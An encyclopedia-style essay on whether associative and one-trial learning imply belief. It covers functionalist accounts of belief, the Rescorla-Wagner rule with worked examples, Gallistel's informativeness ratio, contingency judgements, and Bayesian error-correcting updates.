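# Learning by repeated pairing, learning from a single observation, and the attribution of belief to animals and machines

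## Belief, evidence and two ways of learning

In psychology, learning is a lasting change in what an animal, person or machine does as a result of experience. In philosophy, belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. The two often go together. Someone who learns that a bridge has closed now believes that it has closed. But much learning seems to need no belief, and when the learner cannot talk, it is hard to know which kinds do need it. Philosophers have argued about this at least since Descartes, who denied that animals think, and Hume, who thought it obvious that they do.

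An experimenter plays a tone to a rat in a laboratory cage and, a moment later, sends a brief shock through the floor. The rat mostly ignores the tone at first, but over many such pairings it comes to freeze whenever the tone begins. In a second case, a tenant who has drunk from her kitchen tap every day for six years comes home to a notice on the front door that lead has got into the building's water. She reads the notice once and stops drinking from the tap.

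The tenant and the rat differ in more than how quickly their behavior changed. The tenant stopped because of what the notice was evidence for. It is much less clear whether anything similar is true of the rat, and counting trials can't settle the question. Speed alone is therefore not enough reason to say that the tenant has a new belief and the rat only a new reaction.

### What a belief does

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists define belief by its role, a view called functionalism. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, divide this role into input conditions (what typically produces or revises a belief), internal conditions (how it interacts with other mental states) and output conditions (what it typically makes someone do).

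The tenant's belief that there is lead in the water fits all of this. It came from reading something that supported it. It combines with her other beliefs, so when she remembers that she filled the kettle this morning, she empties it. It also leads to action, but only together with what she wants. She buys bottled water because she wants to stay healthy, while a chemist upstairs who has the same belief takes water from the tap because he wants a contaminated sample for his students. The same belief can lead to different actions, which is one reason behaviour is unreliable evidence for it. The action also need not come soon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and doesn't think about it for several days, while the belief stays in memory, ready for use.

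Functionalists disagree about what plays this role. Representationalists think a belief is a stored internal representation that can cause behaviour. Others, whom Mandelbaum and Ballarini call superficialists, think a belief is a pattern of dispositions, much like extraversion, rather than a single item in the head. On either view, a creature without language could have beliefs. It might store a representation that there is food behind a screen, or be disposed to act as if there were.

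Donald Davidson, the best-known modern opponent of animal belief, argued that belief requires language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* lays out his argument. Anyone who believes something should be capable of surprise on finding it false. Being surprised means thinking that one's earlier belief was false, which requires the concept of belief, and that concept requires language. Peter Carruthers disputed the step about surprise. If someone believes there is a coin in his pocket, reaches in and finds none, then on Carruthers's account his surprise needs only a mechanism that registers the conflict between two contents (coin, no coin) and sets off the familiar effects of alertness, widened eyes and attention to the pocket. The mechanism need not represent that anyone believed anything. Davidson could refuse to call this surprise, but he would then need some other reason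 to think that a believer must have the concept of belief. If Carruthers is right, an animal can revise its beliefs in the light of evidence without knowing that it is doing so.

### What it means to respond to evidence

A state responds to evidence if it changes according to how strongly new information supports or undermines its content. A letter from the water company with a laboratory reading should influence the tenant more than an unsigned note. If the caretaker explains that the notice is left over from last year, the tenant should go back to using the tap. Many theorists describe such changes using credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Mandelbaum and Ballarini write that most people in the field take belief to be "more-or-less" evidence-responsive, a qualification that allows for political and religious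 convictions that seem to resist evidence.

An animal's behavior can be caused by good evidence without being a response to it as evidence. Over forty pairings of a tone with a shock, a rat's fear of the tone grows, and so does the evidence that the next tone will bring a shock. But the fear might depend only on the pairings, in which case it would have grown just as much if there had been some reason to discount them. The learning curve looks the same on either hypothesis, so to tell them apart an experimenter has to change what the pairings are evidence for while keeping the pairings the same.

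### Conditioning and one-trial learning

The rat's training is a case of conditioning, which psychologists define by what the experimenter arranges and what the animal then does. *Simple Minds* (Heyes, 2011) gives the standard definitions. In Pavlovian conditioning, behaviour changes because a cue, such as a tone or a flash of light, predicts an outcome, such as food or a shock. (Textbooks call these the conditioned and unconditioned stimulus.) In instrumental conditioning, behaviour changes because an action, such as pressing a lever, predicts what follows it. An animal's behaviour might also change just because it has been exposed to many lights and a lot of food, so a careful experiment includes a second group that gets the same amount of each with no correlation between them, and only a difference between the groups counts as conditioning.

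These definitions don't mention what happens inside the animal or how many pairings learning takes. They can also cover behaviour that looks like concern for others. Horner and colleagues let six chimpanzees choose between tokens of two colours, one of which brought a piece of banana to both the chooser and a partner next door, and the other only to the chooser. The chimpanzees favoured the token that fed both, but chose at random when no partner was present. Horner and colleagues interpreted this as sensitivity to the needs of others. Heyes offers an explanation based on the noisy paper in which the banana was wrapped. A chimpanzee hears the paper rustle just before she eats, so the sound itself becomes rewarding through Pavlovian conditioning. The token that feeds both animals produces two rustles instead of one, so she learns to choose it through instrumental conditioning. Without a partner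 there is no second rustle, so the preference should disappear, as it did in the experiment.

Heyes does not claim that this is what happened. She thinks that researchers should consider conditioning as a possible explanation in every such case without favoring it by default, and that they have to find experiments for which the rival explanations predict different results.

One-trial learning, usually called *one-shot learning*, is a lasting change in behaviour after a single experience, whatever mechanism produces it. The mechanism can be very simple. *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (2017) reports a clear instance in people. Participants made a series of choices that ended in a reward. After one exposure and one reward, they repeated the correct action in 85% of cases the next time they met a situation two steps from the goal, compared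 with 50% by chance. Some rules for learning from reward predict this. These rules use a record of recent situations and actions, so that a reward at the end can strengthen choices made a few steps earlier. The participants may well have reasoned their way to the right choice, but the result does not require reasoning, because these rules predict it without any comparison of hypotheses.

### Three things called associative

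People who deny that the rat has a belief often say that its learning is "merely associative". "Associative" has at least three uses, and the inference from "associative" to "no belief" is much stronger on some of them than on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, which Mandelbaum and Millière (2025) revised, distinguishes these uses.

In associative learning, two things occur together, or stand in some other suitable relation, and as a result thoughts of one tend to bring on thoughts of the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* compares the simplest version to a footpath that gets easier to walk each time someone uses it.

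An associative link is a mental structure. Someone who has linked salt with pepper will tend to think of pepper when she thinks of salt, without using a rule or reason to get from one to the other. The link is not a claim about salt or pepper. Likewise, a person can have a strong link between *green* and *toucan* without thinking that any toucan is green. That thought would attribute a colour to a bird and could be true or false, whereas a link can only vary in strength.

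In an associative transition, one thought leads to another through a mental association. In the encyclopedia's example, a person thinks that the coffee shop is cold and then, because she associates cold with Idaho, thinks that Russia should annex Idaho. Another person thinks that if the shop is cold, the heating has failed. She notices that the shop is cold and concludes that the heating has failed. Her conclusion, unlike the thought about Idaho, follows logically from what she already thought.

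One can accept one of these without the others. A child whose father cooks as soon as he gets home may come only to associate him with dinner. But the same evenings might lead her to think that if father is home, dinner will come soon, and that thought is a candidate for belief in a way that the association is not. Mourenza (2016), in *(Dis)Appearing Minds*, applies the same point to research on whether apes represent what others think, and argues that this literature has conflated the different uses.

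Associative links matter most for the question of evidence. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only further experience can weaken such a link: meeting one member of the pair without the other, or pairing a liked thing with something unpleasant. Argument has no effect, and someone offered $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper will go on associating them. If the rat has acquired only a link of this kind, it has no belief about shocks. But learning by association does not show that the rat acquired only a link.

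Some psychologists go further and doubt that associative learning exists as a separate kind of learning. Jan De Houwer and his collaborators hold that it consists of forming and testing propositions about what goes with what. *Associative learning without reason or belief* (2009) replies to that view and cites research on animals from honeybees to humans as evidence that associative learning can occur without beliefs about how events are related. Both sides can cite the same conditioned animal, which suggests that calling it "conditioned" does not settle whether it learned by forming beliefs.

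### Speed and evidence are separate questions

How much experience a learner needs before it changes is a separate question from whether the change depends on what the experience is evidence for. All four combinations of answers seem to occur. A test for belief would confuse the two questions if it attributed only associations to a learner that needs many pairings, and belief to one that changes after a single event in light of what the event shows.

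| | Change does not depend on the evidence | Change depends on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (many experiences) | A reader comes to accept a claim because she keeps meeting it | A gambler grows surer, over several hundred throws, that a die favours six |
| Fast (one experience) | A diner who was once sick after eating lutefisk cannot face it again, though she knows that poison on the fish was to blame | A tenant reads one notice and stops drinking from the tap |

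The reader is an example of what psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* cites forty-five years of research in which people came to believe claims, including conspiracy theories, simply through repeated exposure. Reading the same sentence again from the same source provides almost no further evidence for it. The example is also awkward because the reader ends up with something that looks very much like a belief. The diner, an example from the Stanford entry on associationism, learned from a single experience. She has conclusive evidence that the fish itself was harmless, but the smell still makes her feel sick.

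The rat is missing from the table. It belongs somewhere in the slow row, and the open question is which column.

Theorists of learning have long mixed these positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Robert Rescorla and Heyes as associationists who accept abrupt, one-trial learning, and reads Annette Karmiloff-Smith as accepting gradual change without associationism in some areas of learning. Speed is also a weak clue to understanding, because fast learning without understanding is not rare. Food aversions are common, and simple reward rules can produce one-trial learning too. This undercuts a more modest defence of the marker, which is that most learners that change after one event have understood something.

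### Why fast learning looks like thought

One-trial learning is still an attractive marker of belief, partly because the leading models of associative learning were gradual for a long time and seemed unable to explain it. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, quotes Carruthers as saying in 2002 that networks of simple connected units could not explain structured thinking or the one-shot learning of humans and other animals. In the standard example, Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett asked children who did not know the word "chromium" for "the chromium tray, not the red one". Every child handed over the right tray, and in later tests more than half remembered which colour the word referred to. It is hard to describe this without saying that the children worked something out. But if they did, the evidence is their use of the contrast with red, not the fact that they needed only one hearing.

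Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who wrote on animal thought from the 1960s on, states the attraction best. In *Thoughtful Brutes*, Bennett (1988) assumed that behaviour is marked as intentional only by being "flexible, finely and rapidly adaptable to relevant changes in the circumstances". He was discussing whether animals signal on purpose; his earlier books had tried to say when behaviour justifies attributing a belief. The idea is that evolution or training can produce even an elaborate routine, but an adjustment to a new situation is harder to explain without a purpose. For the same reason, he defended anecdotes about animals against the scientific preference for regularities. He thought that a single clever episode that fits no stimulus-response pattern was better evidence of intention than many reliable performances.

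But Bennett asked for adaptation to *relevant* changes, and he did not count every quick adjustment as thought. Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney played vervet monkeys recordings of one group member's alarm calls when there was no danger. After a few false alarms, which is fast by most standards, the others stopped responding normally to that kind of alarm from that monkey. Some took this as evidence that vervets recognise a liar, but Bennett saw only a principle that governs almost all animals, however lowly: "If it doesn't work, drop it".

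Bennett's question about cockerels is more revealing. Peter Marler's group had found that a cockerel that sees an apparent predator is most likely to give the alarm if a hen of its own species is in the next cage, and almost certain to keep quiet if the cage is empty. The cockerel could see into the cage, so Bennett suspected a built-in response to seeing the predator and the hen together. He asked what the bird would do with only indirect evidence of its neighbour, and whether experience could alter what it took as evidence that a hen was there. He guessed that it would do badly. He did not mention in his question how long the bird may take to learn.

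## How repeated pairing changes what an animal expects

Conditioning experiments also test whether experience can change what an animal takes as a sign of something else. Psychologists have usually described the change in the rat with a single number, the tone's associative strength, which represents how strongly the tone predicts the shock. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how this number changes from trial to trial. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* calls this rule the cornerstone of modern theory in the field and also derives it from assumptions about probability.

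### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

After each trial, the strength of a cue changes by a learning rate times the prediction error, which is the difference between the outcome that occurred and the outcome that the animal predicted:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of one cue, and ΔV is the change in it. λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, which modellers usually set to 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't. ΣV is the prediction, the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. In the version in *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing*, the learning rate is αβ, where α depends on the cue, β depends on the outcome, and both are between 0 and 1. The strength of an absent cue stays the same.

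Suppose the learning rate is 0.3 and the rat hears the tone and gets a shock on three trials. The experimenter then stops the shocks but keeps playing the tone, a procedure called extinction.

| Trial | Prediction | Error | Change | New strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, shock | 0 | 1 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2, shock | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3, shock | 0.51 | 0.49 | +0.147 | 0.657 |
| 4, no shock | 0.657 | −0.657 | −0.197 | 0.46 |
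| 5, no shock | 0.46 | −0.46 | −0.138 | 0.322 |

Each shock removes 30% of the remaining error, so the rat learns most on the first trial and less on every trial after it. Ten shocks in a row would bring the strength to 0.97. (Correcting an error by small steps in this way is a simple case of gradient descent, the method by which engineers train neural networks.)

The rule allows fast learning. With a learning rate of 0.9, a single pairing raises the strength from 0 to 0.9.

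### Pairings that teach nothing

Rescorla and Wagner's main change to earlier rules was to calculate the error from the summed strength of all the cues present. In a rule that Bush and Mosteller had published in 1951, the error for each cue depended only on that cue's own strength. Leon Kamin's experiments on blocking, from the late 1960s, showed why this was not enough. Kamin first taught rats that a noise predicts a shock. He then presented a light together with the noise, followed by the same shock. When he tested the light alone, the rats showed little fear of it. Other rats, which had only encountered the noise and the light together, feared the light.

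With a learning rate of 0.3, ten pairings of the noise with shock leave a prediction error of about 0.03. The light and the noise then share that remainder, so the light's associative strength never exceeds 0.015. If a rat instead starts with both cues at zero, each cue gains 0.3 on the first trial and ends up near 0.5. The light is paired with shock equally often in both cases, but in the blocking case the earlier training with the noise has already removed most of the prediction error.

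Rescorla's 1968 contingency experiments used only one signal, a two-minute noise, with much longer gaps between one noise and the next. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* (Gallistel, 2025) describes the two most important groups of rats. One group received shocks at random times, at an average of 0.26 a minute, but only while the noise was on. The control group received shocks at the same average rate all the time, so a shock was equally likely at every moment. Both groups therefore got about the same number of shocks during the noise. If an association simply grew with every pairing, it should have formed equally well in both groups. But only the rats shocked just during the noise learned to fear it much more than they feared the chamber.

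Rescorla also tested intermediate cases, measuring fear by how much the rats slowed their lever pressing for food when the cue came on. He kept the chance of a shock during the cue at 40% and varied the chance of a shock in equally long periods without the cue. The rats feared the cue less as the chance of a shock without it rose, and they no longer feared it when both chances were 40%.

The rule explains this if the chamber, which is present on every trial, counts as a cue. When the noise is off, only the chamber's strength changes, and it settles around the chance of a shock without the noise. When the noise is on, the combined strength of the noise and chamber settles around the chance of a shock with the noise. If the learning rate is the same on trials with and without a shock, the noise's own strength settles around the difference between the two chances. At 0.26 shocks a minute, the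 chance of at least one shock during a two-minute noise is about 40%. So the noise's strength should end at 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 in the group with shocks only during the noise, and at 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 in the control group.

A statistician who wanted to know whether the noise predicts shocks might do the same subtraction. But the results don't show that the rats treated the pairings as evidence, or saw that in the control group they were evidence of nothing, because an animal that followed the rule would behave the same way without considering any hypothesis about the noise. The results do rule out the crudest view of conditioning, on which an animal merely counts how often two things have occurred together.

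### What a single strength leaves out

An animal that learned by this rule would keep no record of its history except one number for each cue. With a rate of 0.3, the latest trial has a weight of 0.3 in the current strength, the trial before it 0.21, and the one before that 0.147. A trial ten before the latest has a weight below 0.01. The rat could not work out from these numbers how many trials there were or which of them brought a shock.

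Suppose a rat has heard one tone twice, each time followed by a shock, and the tone's strength is now 0.51. The rat has heard a second tone two hundred times, with a shock following about half the time, and that tone's strength has fluctuated around 0.5 and now also happens to be 0.51. If a shock follows the next presentation of either tone, that tone's strength rises by 0.147. Someone who had kept count would change her estimate much less for the second tone than for the first, because one more observation adds little to two hundred. *Confidence of probabilistic predictions modulates the cortical response to pain* contrasts the rule, which gives every new observation the same weight, with a Bayesian model, in which the weight depends on how confident the learner already is.

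The rule also can't distinguish a tone the rat has never heard from one it learned to fear and then stopped fearing, since both have a strength near zero. Animals do distinguish them. If an animal stops responding to a cue during extinction and then rests for an hour or a day, it often responds again the next time the cue comes, though usually more weakly than before extinction. This is called spontaneous recovery, and the rule doesn't predict it because strengths change only on trials and there were none during the rest. Retraining after extinction is also usually much faster than the original training. Both findings show that extinction does not erase the first learning.

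One way to fix the rule is to store two numbers, one for excitation and one for an inhibition that builds up during extinction and fades with rest. This would explain the recovery while staying close to the original rule, but the rat would still have no record of why the shocks had stopped.

### Smooth averages and sudden changes

Textbook learning curves rise smoothly, as the rule predicts, but most of them show group averages. *Slow or sudden* traces criticism of this averaging to Krechevsky in the 1930s, who insisted that valid information about behaviour has to come from the individual animal, and to Estes in the 1950s.

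A group's average response can rise gradually even when no animal in the group learns gradually. Suppose that, in a group of a hundred rats, 30% of those not yet responding suddenly begin to respond at full strength on each trial. Then 30% of the group responds after one trial, 51% after two, and about 66% after three. This average follows exactly the curve that the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives for a single rat with a learning rate of 0.3, although each rat's own curve is a single jump.

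In 2004 Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined the records of individual animals from several kinds of conditioning experiment and reported that responding often began abruptly after a delay. They argued that the smooth learning curve came from averaging across animals. They favoured a theory in which an animal accumulates evidence about when or how often the outcome comes, and starts to respond once that evidence passes a threshold.

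Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, tested this on rats at the University of Sydney. A sound or light lasted 30 seconds and ended with a food pellet, on 360 trials over 18 days, and Harris counted how often each rat put its head into the food tray while it waited. He fitted a Weibull function, a curve that can rise gradually or in a sudden step, to each of 22 records. The average rat began to respond around trial 24 and then took another 129 trials to climb from 10% to 90% of its final level. The length of that climb ranged from 7 to 357 trials.

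Harris also fitted the gradual curve that the error-correction rule predicts, adding a threshold that the strength must pass before the rat responds. This curve explained on average 30.0% of the variation, about as much as the flexible curve's 30.3%. Neither figure is high, because a rat's responses vary a good deal from one trial to the next. Since the two curves fit about equally well, a delay followed by a rise is not evidence against gradual learning, though the tie doesn't show that the rule is true.

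Gallistel's group had published an algorithm that finds the trial on which an animal's behaviour changes most. When Harris aligned all his rats' records on that trial, their average response jumped sharply from one trial to the next. He then generated artificial records from smooth curves with random noise added, ran the same algorithm on them, and got the same jump. An algorithm that searches a noisy record for a big change tends to pick a trial where random noise makes the change look bigger. So the jump was not evidence that any rat had learned suddenly.

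People can report what they expect from moment to moment, which makes it easier to see how their expectations change. In a 2014 study by Gallistel and colleagues, participants drew coloured rings one at a time from a box on a computer screen and used a slider to show what share of the rings they thought had a given colour. The true share changed now and then without warning. Participants left the slider where it was for a while and then moved it, sometimes a long way, whereas a learner that followed the error-correction rule would adjust its estimate a little after every ring. They also took back earlier reports that the box had changed. Gallistel and his colleagues concluded that people test hypotheses about when the box changed. In a later experiment, participants still held their estimates for a while and then changed them in steps, even when the true share changed smoothly.

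Defenders of trial-by-trial learning replied that the participants had two tasks, to estimate the share and to decide whether it had changed. Their model used an error-correction rule for the estimate and accumulated evidence up to a threshold for the decision. In simulations it reproduced the staircase pattern and the second thoughts, so they considered the rejection of trial-by-trial models premature. *Further perceptions of probability* (Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, 2024) found that whether people update accurately and in steps depends on what they know about the task beforehand and on how they have to respond. If so, the steps may partly reflect how the experimenter asks the question.

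### Trials and elapsed time

Gallistel (2025) criticizes the notion of a trial. To apply their rule to the contingency experiments, Rescorla and Wagner needed trials during the long silences, when nothing was happening. They divided the session into two-minute segments and treated each as one trial, with a shock on 40% of the segments in which shocks could occur. For the rats that got shocks only during the noise, the imagined trials without noise or shock kept the chamber's associative strength low.

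Gallistel objects that the absence of a shock can affect an animal only if it expected one at a particular time. When shocks come at random, there is no such time. The length of a segment is also arbitrary. At 0.26 shocks a minute, a two-minute segment has about a 40% chance of containing a shock, a one-minute segment 23%, and a one-second segment 0.4%. Shorter segments add trials without a shock while the number of shocks stays the same, so all the strengths shrink towards zero. This is a serious problem for the 1972 simulation. It may not defeat error correction in general, since some later models run in continuous time and do not divide the session into trials.

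Gallistel replaces the probability of a shock per trial with a ratio he calls informativeness. When the outcome comes only with the cue, this is the average time between outcomes divided by the average wait for the outcome once the cue has begun. Suppose a rat has been in a chamber for six hours when a noise starts, and a shock follows one second later. The ratio is 21,600. Gallistel calculates a p-value of 0.0027 for this one pairing and puts the odds against coincidence at 370 to 1. The last step is a mistake, because a p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the noise and the shock are unrelated, not the odds that they are unrelated. But the ratio does take into account how long the rat had gone without a shock, which a count of pairings leaves out.

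According to Gallistel, an animal needs roughly k/(ι − 1) outcomes before it starts to respond, where ι is the informativeness and k is the value of ι at which a typical animal learns from a single outcome. Animals should therefore learn in fewer trials when the trials are further apart, and they do. In one experiment he cites, the typical thirsty mouse needed 92 rewards when the ratio was 60 and 8.5 when it was 600. A defender of the Rescorla-Wagner rule can choose a higher learning rate for the second group, but the rule does not predict that rate.

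Evidence from rats had been mixed until Harris and Gallistel (2026), in *Information, certainty, and learning*, trained 14 groups with ratios from 1.5 to 300. The rats needed fewer trials at higher ratios. In the fitted curves, doubling the ratio divided the number of trials by about 1.5 or 1.6. Harris and Gallistel describe this relationship as similar to the one in pigeons, for which doubling the ratio halves the number of trials, but the confidence intervals for the rats exclude the pigeons' value.

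These findings are compatible with Harris's earlier ones from 2011. His rats waited 30 seconds for food that came every 300 seconds on average, a ratio of 10. Gallistel expects most animals to learn from one outcome at a ratio of around 250, so at a ratio of 10 they should need about 28 outcomes (250/9) before they start to respond. Harris's rats started at trial 24 on average. The formula doesn't predict the further 129 trials they took to reach nearly their full rate, so an animal's timing could determine when it starts to respond while the response still grows gradually.

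Gallistel goes much further and argues that animals keep a time-stamped record of past events, because working out a ratio after one shock requires looking back over the time spent in the chamber. Such a record would preserve the information that a single strength discards, including the number of observations. The evidence for it is indirect, since it comes from when animals start to respond and how fast they respond afterwards. A single memory trace that faded at a fixed rate could hardly explain why the same ratios matter over seconds and over hours. Many traces fading at different rates might explain this better, and they would carry information about elapsed time without listing any events.

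## Whether gradual accumulation can be rational

An animal that kept a record of past events would have something to reason from, but one that kept only a strength for each cue seems to have less. Many philosophers would deny that such a strength could be rational or irrational, however well it matched the world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mandelbaum and Millière write that associationist theories share a commitment to the "arationality" of thought. On these theories, a person's ideas go together because of what has happened to her, not because she has reasons to connect them.

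### Causes, links and truth

One argument for this view relies on the difference between causing a state and giving a reason for it. Repeatedly pairing the tone with a shock causes the rat to fear the tone, but a drug might cause the same fear without giving the rat any reason to expect a shock.

This argument proves less than it seems to. The notice on the door both caused the tenant to believe that there was lead in the water and supported that belief. To show that pairings are mere causes, we would have to show that they have the same effect when they support nothing. Rescorla's contingency experiments are evidence against this, since his rats feared the noise much less when shocks were just as common without it. But this sensitivity to evidence is narrow. If a faulty switch had produced all the shocks and someone then repaired it, the Rescorla-Wagner rule would not lower the strength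 of the association before the next trial.

A different argument, made by Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond in 2009, is that people learn about paired events by forming propositions, which can be true or false, whereas a link can only be strong or weak. *Associative Learning as Higher Order Cognition* (De Houwer and Hughes, 2015) gives the example of doctors who find a substance more often in the blood of cancer patients than in other people's. If the substance causes the cancer, it makes sense to filter it out, but if the cancer produces the substance, filtering is pointless. A doctor who merely associated the two would have the same link in either case, so she could not use it to decide whether to filter. And if a link cannot be true or false, it is hard to see how evidence could support it.

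But a credence isn't true or false either. If a forecaster is 70% confident of rain and the day stays dry, she wasn't exactly wrong, though her forecasts over many days can be accurate or inaccurate. The associative strength of a tone can likewise match or fail to match the chance of a shock. Defenders of the argument can answer that a credence is always a credence in some claim, while an associative strength is only a number attached to a pair of representations. This is a fair point about the number, but whether the animal's state has content also depends on what the state does.

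Papineau and Heyes (2006), in *Rational or associative?*, think that what an animal learns by association often has content. Suppose a bird has learned to peck a lever because pecking brought food. The learning has changed something in the bird, and the biological purpose of this kind of learning is to produce that change when pecking leads to food. The change also combines with hunger and the sight of the lever to make the bird peck. Papineau and Heyes find it natural to describe the bird as carrying the information that pecking here leads to food. That information is false if the experimenter disconnects the lever. It may still be poorer than what the doctor needs, since it might not distinguish causes from effects.

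### What can change an association

Associations also seem to change in the wrong way to be rational, since only further experience can weaken them. Locke wrote that once two ideas have combined, "it is not in the power of reason to help us", though time may. Mandelbaum (2014) turns this into a test in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, concluding that if a good argument changes an attitude directly, the attitude was not an association.

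Mandelbaum applied the test to implicit biases, which are reactions to social groups that people may not endorse. Psychologists measure these reactions indirectly, for instance by how fast people sort words and faces, and most took them to be associations. Gawronski and colleagues showed participants a photograph of a stranger with statements that were all favourable or all unfavourable, then told them whether this stranger liked or disliked a second one. If associations simply add up, a second stranger whom a nasty person dislikes should seem doubly unpleasant. But on an indirect measure, participants liked the second stranger. Mandelbaum points out that inhibiting an association could remove a dislike but couldn't turn it into a liking.

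In another experiment, Briñol and colleagues gave students arguments for hiring more African American professors. The strong arguments promised more and better teachers with no rise in tuition fees, while one weak argument was that the university would look trendy. The two texts mentioned African American professors equally often, but students who read the strong arguments then had more favourable scores on an indirect test. Mandelbaum concludes that implicit biases are unconscious beliefs with the structure of sentences.

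The Gawronski result is more useful because its first stage was ordinary conditioning. Repeated pairings gave participants an attitude, which then combined with a new piece of information roughly as a belief would. The argument-strength result is easier to explain by association. The researchers controlled how often the words occurred on the page, but a strong argument may also lead readers to think of more good things about the professors, and those thoughts could form new associations. Byrd (2019), in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments*, argues that even genuine non-associative methods of changing implicit bias would refute both the received view and its recent rival. Mandelbaum admits that the indirect tests correlate poorly with one another, so they may not all measure the same kind of state.

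Mandelbaum's principle comes close to defining a structure as associative if only certain kinds of experience can change it. So whatever implicit biases are, the principle cannot show that a conditioned rat has only an association. Researchers would still have to find out whether only those kinds of experience can change the rat's fear.

There is a further problem with using the principle against gradual learning. If the rat's state is an estimate of how often shocks follow tones, then more tones, with and without shocks, are just what ought to change it. Extinction would be a response to evidence, though perhaps to only one kind. This defence does not carry over to every state that pairings produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Associationist Theories of Thought* mention that extinction does little to likes and dislikes that people acquire through pairing, and a dislike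 that outlasts so many neutral encounters is not behaving like an estimate of a frequency. (It might still be reasonable. If several people have told me that a man is cruel, seeing his photograph without comment is no evidence that he is kind.)

### Judging how strongly two events are related

Shanks (2010), in *The rational analysis of learning*, begins with what learning by association is good for, which is mainly predicting events and controlling them. By that standard, people learn rationally if they come to think that two events go together only when they do. Statisticians can measure whether they do with a quantity called delta-P:

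ΔP = P(outcome | cue) − P(outcome | no cue)

ΔP is the probability of the outcome when the cue is present minus its probability when the cue is absent. Suppose 16 of 20 patients with a rash have a certain disease, as do 6 of 20 without it. Then ΔP is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Someone who looked only at the patients with the rash would overestimate how well it predicts the disease. For Rescorla's control rats, which were as likely to get a shock without the noise as with it, ΔP was zero.

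To find out whether people are sensitive to this difference, psychologists show them such cases one at a time and then ask how strongly the cue and the outcome are related. De Houwer and Beckers (2002) note that the procedure is very similar to Pavlovian conditioning, with judgements in place of responses such as freezing. Shanks (1995) argued that people's judgements come very close to ΔP, even when several cues compete to predict the same outcome. He thought that an associative process arrives at about the right answer by adjusting the strengths of links, without people calculating ΔP in their heads. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can do this, as it did for the rats, because the background absorbs the outcomes that come without the cue.

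If Shanks is right, a person's accuracy doesn't show that she reasoned, nor does an associative mechanism show that her judgement is bad. But people's judgements also depart from ΔP, because they are affected by the order of the patients, while ΔP depends only on how many there were of each kind. López, Shanks and colleagues (1998) found this effect in four experiments, in *Effects of Trial Order on Contingency Judgments*. When they arranged the cases in two distinct blocks, participants' ratings leaned towards the more recent block. Chapman (1991), in *Trial Order Affects Cue Interaction in Contingency Judgment*, had students judge how well several symptoms predicted a disease, and found that order also affected how one symptom's apparent value depended on the others.

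ΔP is also limited as a standard of rationality because it does not depend on sample size. It is the same for 4 patients as for 400 if the proportions are the same, although the larger sample is much better evidence.

### A Bayesian rule for correcting errors

A statistician who takes account of sample size can still learn by correcting errors. Suppose she wants to know the chance that a shock follows a tone, and she knows that this chance never changes. Before the first tone she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If s of the first n tones bring a shock, Bayes's theorem gives her this estimate for the next one:

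estimate = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

It is as if she had started with one imaginary shock and one imaginary omission, so her first estimate is 1/2. Now she hears another tone. Let x be 1 if a shock follows and 0 if it doesn't. She adds x to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom. Since s + 1 equals her old estimate times n + 2, she can write the result in another way:

new estimate = old estimate + (x − old estimate) / (n + 3)

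The expression in brackets is the prediction error. So her estimate moves towards what happened by a fraction of the error, as a cue's strength does under the Rescorla-Wagner rule when no other cue is present. Unlike the fraction in that rule, hers shrinks with each observation. It is 1/3 for the first observation, 1/4 for the second, and 1/103 by the time she has heard 100 tones.

The table shows how one missing shock, after an unbroken run of shocks, changes her estimate and a strength with a constant learning rate of 0.2. The strength starts at zero.

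| Pairings before the omission | Bayesian estimate, before → after | Strength at a rate of 0.2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 → 0.500 | 0.200 → 0.160 |
| 10 | 0.917 → 0.846 | 0.893 → 0.714 |
| 100 | 0.990 → 0.981 | 1.000 → 0.800 |

The two columns move in opposite directions. The statistician learns less from an omission the more tones she has heard. At a constant rate, an omission after 100 pairings lowers the strength five times as much as an omission after one. A constant rate is a mistake if the chance of a shock is fixed, and it would also produce very bad estimates when the order of events is misleading. After 50 pairings and then 50 omissions, the statistician's estimate is 0.5, as it would be for any other order. The constant-rate strength is close to zero, and it would be close to 1 if the omissions had come first.

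Gradual learning can still be rational. The statistician also learns in small steps, each exactly as large as the evidence warrants. Unlike an animal that stores only an associative strength, she keeps a second number, n, and uses it to decide how much the next observation should count.

Researchers often get the same result by tracking uncertainty instead of a count. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* uses a model in which the learning rate is the variance of the current estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise in each observation. Each observation reduces the variance of the estimate but not the variance of the noise, so the rate falls. If the two variances are equal at the start, the rate is 1/2 for the first observation, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third.

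### When old evidence goes out of date

The statistician's method has a serious weakness outside the laboratory, where probabilities change, because it adjusts slowly. Suppose the shocks stop for good after 100 pairings. Her estimate does not fall below one half until she has heard 101 tones without a shock. With a constant learning rate of 0.2, the strength of the association falls below one half after four.

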